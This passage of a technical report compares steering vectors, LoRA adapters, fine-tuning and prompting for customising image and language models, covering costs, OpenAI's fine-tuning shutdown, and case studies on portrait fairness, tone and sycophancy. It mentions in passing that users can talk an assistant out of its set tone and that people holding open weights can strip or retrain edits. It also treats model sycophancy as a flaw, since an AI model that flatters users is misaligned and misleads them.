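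This assumes that every GPU does the same amount of work in an hour, that one training run covers every prompt, that the trained model adds no time per picture, and that the corrections are equally good. The two multiples come from methods for leaving things out of a picture, so they show the range of delays but not the options for balancing portraits.

In *FairFlow*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) timed four methods for balancing traits such as gender and race in portraits generated by Stable Diffusion 3. Fair Diffusion adds instructions about gender or race, FairImagen shifts the text embedding towards a neutral one, and Weak Guidance adds the embedding of a chosen trait. Their own method, FairFlow, adds trained vectors to the activations that represent the picture, at a few layers and only early in denoising.

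| Method | Extra seconds per picture | Pictures until the extra time reaches 384 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fair Diffusion | 6.002 | 230,000 |
| FairImagen | 3.240 | 427,000 |
| Weak Guidance | 0.166 | 8.3 million |
| FairFlow | 0.056 | 25 million |

FairFlow's vectors need some training of their own, which the table leaves out.

Training an image model can also take less than 384 GPU-hours. *FairGen* (2024) reports training small adapters in one hour, without increasing the 6.2 seconds needed to generate each picture. If that training used one GPU, such an adapter would make up for its training time after about 600 pictures compared with Fair Diffusion, and 64,000 compared with FairFlow. But some trained methods add computing time to each picture. In *LightFair*'s comparison, a fine-tuning method called BalancingAct took 0.138 seconds per denoising step, more than twice LightFair's 0.063.

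### Criteria other than computing

Ostermann and colleagues rate methods for adapting language models on eight criteria. Reliability means that a change has a consistent effect when someone repeats or slightly varies a request. Specificity means that the change affects little besides its target, and composability means that it combines well with other changes. The table gives their plus, zero and minus ratings in words.

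| Criterion | Prompting | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Difference-of-means vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Mixed | Good | Good | Good |
| Generalisation | Mixed | Good | Good | Mixed |
| Specificity | Mixed | Poor | Mixed | Good |
| Compute efficiency | Good | Poor | Good | Good |
| Data efficiency | Good | Poor | Mixed | Good |
| Composability | Good | Poor | Good | Mixed |
| Usability | Good | Poor | Poor | Mixed |
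| Reversibility | Good | Poor | Good | Good |

The researchers call these ratings "indicative rather than definitive", and several look doubtful next to the experiments.

The "good" rating for the reliability of steering vectors comes from tests on text similar to the examples used to make the vectors. Subbiah and colleagues found that many vectors tuned on short questions had much less effect on emails and summaries. In the image model Stable Diffusion 3, plain difference vectors did not improve gender balance at all. On a fairness scale where 1 means an even split, the FairFlow team measured 0.090 with these vectors, compared with 0.113 for the unmodified model and 0.597 with trained vectors. Sambandham and Schön showed that difference vectors did work on a related model when added to the text embedding, so where someone adds a vector may matter as much as how they make it.

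*IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) found another limit in its steering methods, which looked up information relevant to each prompt in a knowledge graph. When the researchers removed the entry that matched the prompt, every steering configuration scored worse than the unmodified model on a combined measure of bias and prompt-following. Doubling the steering strength reduced bias but made the combined score even worse.

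Vectors, too, should probably be rated "mixed" for specificity. Ostermann and colleagues support the higher rating with a study in which steering lowered general-knowledge scores by only 2–4%, but such scores miss most side effects. In the experiments described earlier, steering had side effects on dozens of other behaviours, including large changes in refusals.

The evidence on composability is inconsistent. According to the paper's main text, combining LoRA adapters cleanly "remains challenging", but LoRA has a good rating in its table. For steering, adding vectors for two writing preferences weakened both, but *EquiSteer* (2026) balanced four traits at once in image models. EquiSteer removes any existing signal for the chosen trait from the activations before adding that trait. The table below shows how far group shares were from an even split, in percentage points, for the image model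 SDXL.

| Trait | Unmodified | Balanced alone | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 38 | 7.5 | 1.2 |
| Race | 17–19 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Age | 28 | 11.5 | 15.8 |
| Body type | 32 | 22.0 | 16.2 |

Only age became clearly worse when the methods were combined. How well steering methods combine therefore seems to depend on how they handle signals already present.

The poor reversibility rating for full fine-tuning assumes that the owner has to retrain from the base model. An owner who kept the old weights can reload them in minutes. The criteria also leave out resistance to removal, which often conflicts with reversibility. Whoever runs the model can easily switch off a steering vector, which is useful in a service but a weakness in an open-weight release.

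### Hosted fine-tuning and model retirement

A customer who can't download a model can fine-tune it only as long as the provider allows it. OpenAI opened its fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and thousands of organisations later trained hundreds of thousands of models. The company predicted that the vast majority of organisations would eventually have customised models. As late as 2025, it called fine-tuning "the tailored option", according to the software company Tessl.

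OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. Organisations that had never used it have been unable to start since May 7, 2026. On July 2, OpenAI stopped accepting new jobs from organisations that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Nobody will be able to create new jobs after January 6, 2027.

Existing fine-tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires their base models. It will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on January 14, eight days after the last training jobs. OpenAI announced this on October 14, giving three months' notice, although its policy is to give at least six months for generally available models. The minimum notice is three months for image models, and preview models can be retired with about two weeks' notice.

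Other companies still support customised models, mainly by building on open weights. Amazon hosts open models with customers' LoRA adapters on its SageMaker AI and Bedrock services. Thinking Machines Lab sells Tinker, a service that runs the training (Contrary Research, *Thinking Machines Lab*). A customer who has the adapter and can download the base model depends much less on one provider's decisions, because another company can host both.

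The retirement of base models also changes the break-even calculation. OpenAI plans to shut down the April 2026 version of its gpt-image-2 model in February 2027, less than ten months after the date in its name. If a base model lasts 300 days, training has to recover its cost within that time. In the language-model example, that takes about 320 requests a day if the alternative is an uncached instruction, and about 27,000 a day if the instruction is cached.

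A steering vector, adapter or weight edit is made for one base model, so its owner has to remake it when switching to another. A prompt can usually be reused, but it may have a different effect on the new model. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both models and compare the outputs, delays and prices before switching. Storing the prompt in one's own code is also safest, since OpenAI scheduled its service for storing reusable prompts to shut down on November 30, 2026.

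### Many variants on one model

FairFlow argues against fine-tuning partly because it requires keeping a separate checkpoint for each fairness target. This is a problem with fully fine-tuned models, but a much smaller one with LoRA, because many adapters can share one copy of the base model.

Adapters save memory and reduce idle time. Fifty full copies of the example model take 800 GB, while one copy and fifty rank-16 adapters take about 20 GB, which fits on a single H100. *Efficiently serve dozens of fine-tuned models with vLLM on Amazon SageMaker AI* (Robinson, Saupe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of five customers who each use 10% of a GPU. With separate models they would pay for five mostly idle GPUs, but with adapters they can share one. The server can also process requests for different adapters in the same batch, so the base model's calculations still benefit from batching.

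Serving several adapters from one model needs well-designed software. Amazon's first version for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, took ten times as long as the base model to produce the first token because it recompiled part of itself for every new prompt length. After fixing this and tuning the calculations, Robinson and colleagues got 171 tokens per second and a first-token wait of 124 milliseconds from a 20-billion-weight model with eight adapters loaded.

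Adapters suit a service with a fixed set of variants, such as one tone for each of 50 clients. A steering vector is more convenient if the strength of the effect changes with every request.

### An image service that wants balanced portraits

Suppose a service runs its own copy of an open-weight image model and makes 10,000 portraits a day at 2 seconds each. Customers ask for portraits of people in all kinds of occupations, and the service may want different targets in different countries. The service has full access to the model, a high volume and a variable target, and its customers can't change the software.

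The service should use a fast steering method and choose each picture's target at random, so that it can set different probabilities for each country. FairFlow would add about nine minutes of GPU time a day and take almost seven years to reach 384 GPU-hours. Fair Diffusion would add almost 17 GPU-hours a day and reach that total in about 23 days.

The best method depends on the model. FairFlow works on newer models that process text and image together, such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev. EquiSteer works on models with cross-attention and does particularly well on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each percentage in the table comes from 1,000 pictures, and the last column is an average over eight professions.

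| Version | Women among CEOs | Men among nurses | Average distance from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3.0% | 0.7% | 40 points |
| Formula-based weight edit | 2.7% | 0.3% | 40 points |
| Fine-tuned | 19.0% | 20.8% | 26 points |
| EquiSteer | 48.3% | 43.2% | 5 points |

This comparison probably underrates the weight edit. Gandikota and colleagues had reduced the gender gap by two thirds with the same method, and the edited model here matched prompts unusually badly, which suggests that something went wrong. EquiSteer's result is still strong enough to make it a sensible first choice.

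The service must also leave pictures unchanged when the customer has specified a gender. EquiSteer checks the activations once, at the first denoising step, and doesn't change the picture if they show that the prompt specifies the trait. On a scale where 0.5 is perfect, pictures for prompts that asked for a man scored 0.230 without this check and 0.495 with it.

That check won't catch every prompt that needs an exception. "The signers of the Declaration of Independence" doesn't mention gender or race, but an accurate picture would show only white men. Google temporarily stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people after a backlash over historically inaccurate ones. The service should use a separate classifier or a language model to recognise named people and historical scenes, and turn steering off for them.

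Group pictures need a different method, because a single shift tends to give everyone the same traits. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) steers each person separately. This raised the time per picture from 7.8 seconds to 12.3 for two people and 16.8 for four. If 1,000 of the daily pictures show two people, the method adds about 1.25 GPU-hours a day, which is acceptable as long as the service doesn't also use it for single portraits.

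Before launch, the service should generate about 384 pictures for each of its most common occupations and record the share of women in each set. FairFlow's average fairness score of 0.597 corresponds to a gender split of roughly 70:30, so some occupations will need their own steering strengths. If steering can't correct an important occupation, the service should try a small trained adapter next.

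### A firm that wants a fixed tone from a hosted model

A firm that uses a closed model through the provider's interface can't add a steering vector to make every answer from its customer-service assistant sound calm and formal. If the provider is OpenAI and the firm has never fine-tuned a model there, it can't fine-tune one now either.

The firm should write a prompt, because a formal tone is easy to describe and recent models follow such instructions well. At the Claude Fable 5.2 prices used earlier, a 200-token instruction adds $1.60 per thousand requests without caching, or $160 a month at 100,000 requests. Saving that amount is unlikely to justify moving to another model.

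In the OpenAI forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, one user reported fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to create characters because prompting and retrieved documents didn't produce a consistent personality. This is a single anecdote about an older model, and a detailed character is harder to maintain than a formal tone, but it is a good reason to test long conversations as well as first replies.

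A user may also get the assistant to drop its tone. This would be embarrassing at worst, so the firm can accept occasional failures, or have a small model check each answer and request another when the tone is wrong. Protecting customers' money or private data would require stronger safeguards than a prompt.

The firm should keep a few hundred real requests, with customers' details removed, and a short scoring guide. When the provider retires the model, the firm can run the same requests through the replacement and adjust the prompt's wording. If no prompt scores well enough, it can train a LoRA adapter on an open-weight model and rent space on a multi-adapter service. It should compare the quality of the answers as well as the tone, because the open model may be less capable.

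### A developer who releases open weights

A developer is about to publish an 8-billion-parameter language model and wants to make it less sycophantic. After the release, the developer cannot recall the model or control the software around it, so the change has to be in the weights.

The number of requests doesn't matter here, because neither a weight edit nor a merged adapter adds computation per request. The developer should first try the training-free task vector, which greatly reduced sycophancy in a model of this size in Perin and colleagues' tests, without harming general knowledge or arithmetic. Steer2Edit reduced sycophancy further but damaged general knowledge, which makes it a poor choice for a general-purpose model.

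Those tests used prompts that told the model to be sycophantic, so the developer also has to test ordinary conversations in which a user is wrong and hopes for agreement. If the edit reduces sycophancy only when the prompt asks for it, the next step is fine-tuning on examples of polite disagreement. If the sycophancy comes from the developer's own fine-tuning data, it would be better to correct the data and repeat that fine-tuning.

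The full before-and-after test described earlier takes less than three GPU-hours, so it is well worth running before releasing a file that the developer can't take back. The developer should also repeat the main tests on 8-bit and 4-bit copies, since many people will compress the model and the rounding can distort a small edit.

None of these methods prevents someone with the weights from deliberately training the trait back in, or from downloading the unedited model if the developer has published it. Users can also undo the change by accident when they fine-tune the model, but this is easier to prevent. The developer can fine-tune a copy on harmless data, which takes about 13 minutes of GPU time for the example LoRA run, and check whether the sycophancy returns. If it does, the developer should warn users in the documentation to test for it again after any fine-tuning of their own.
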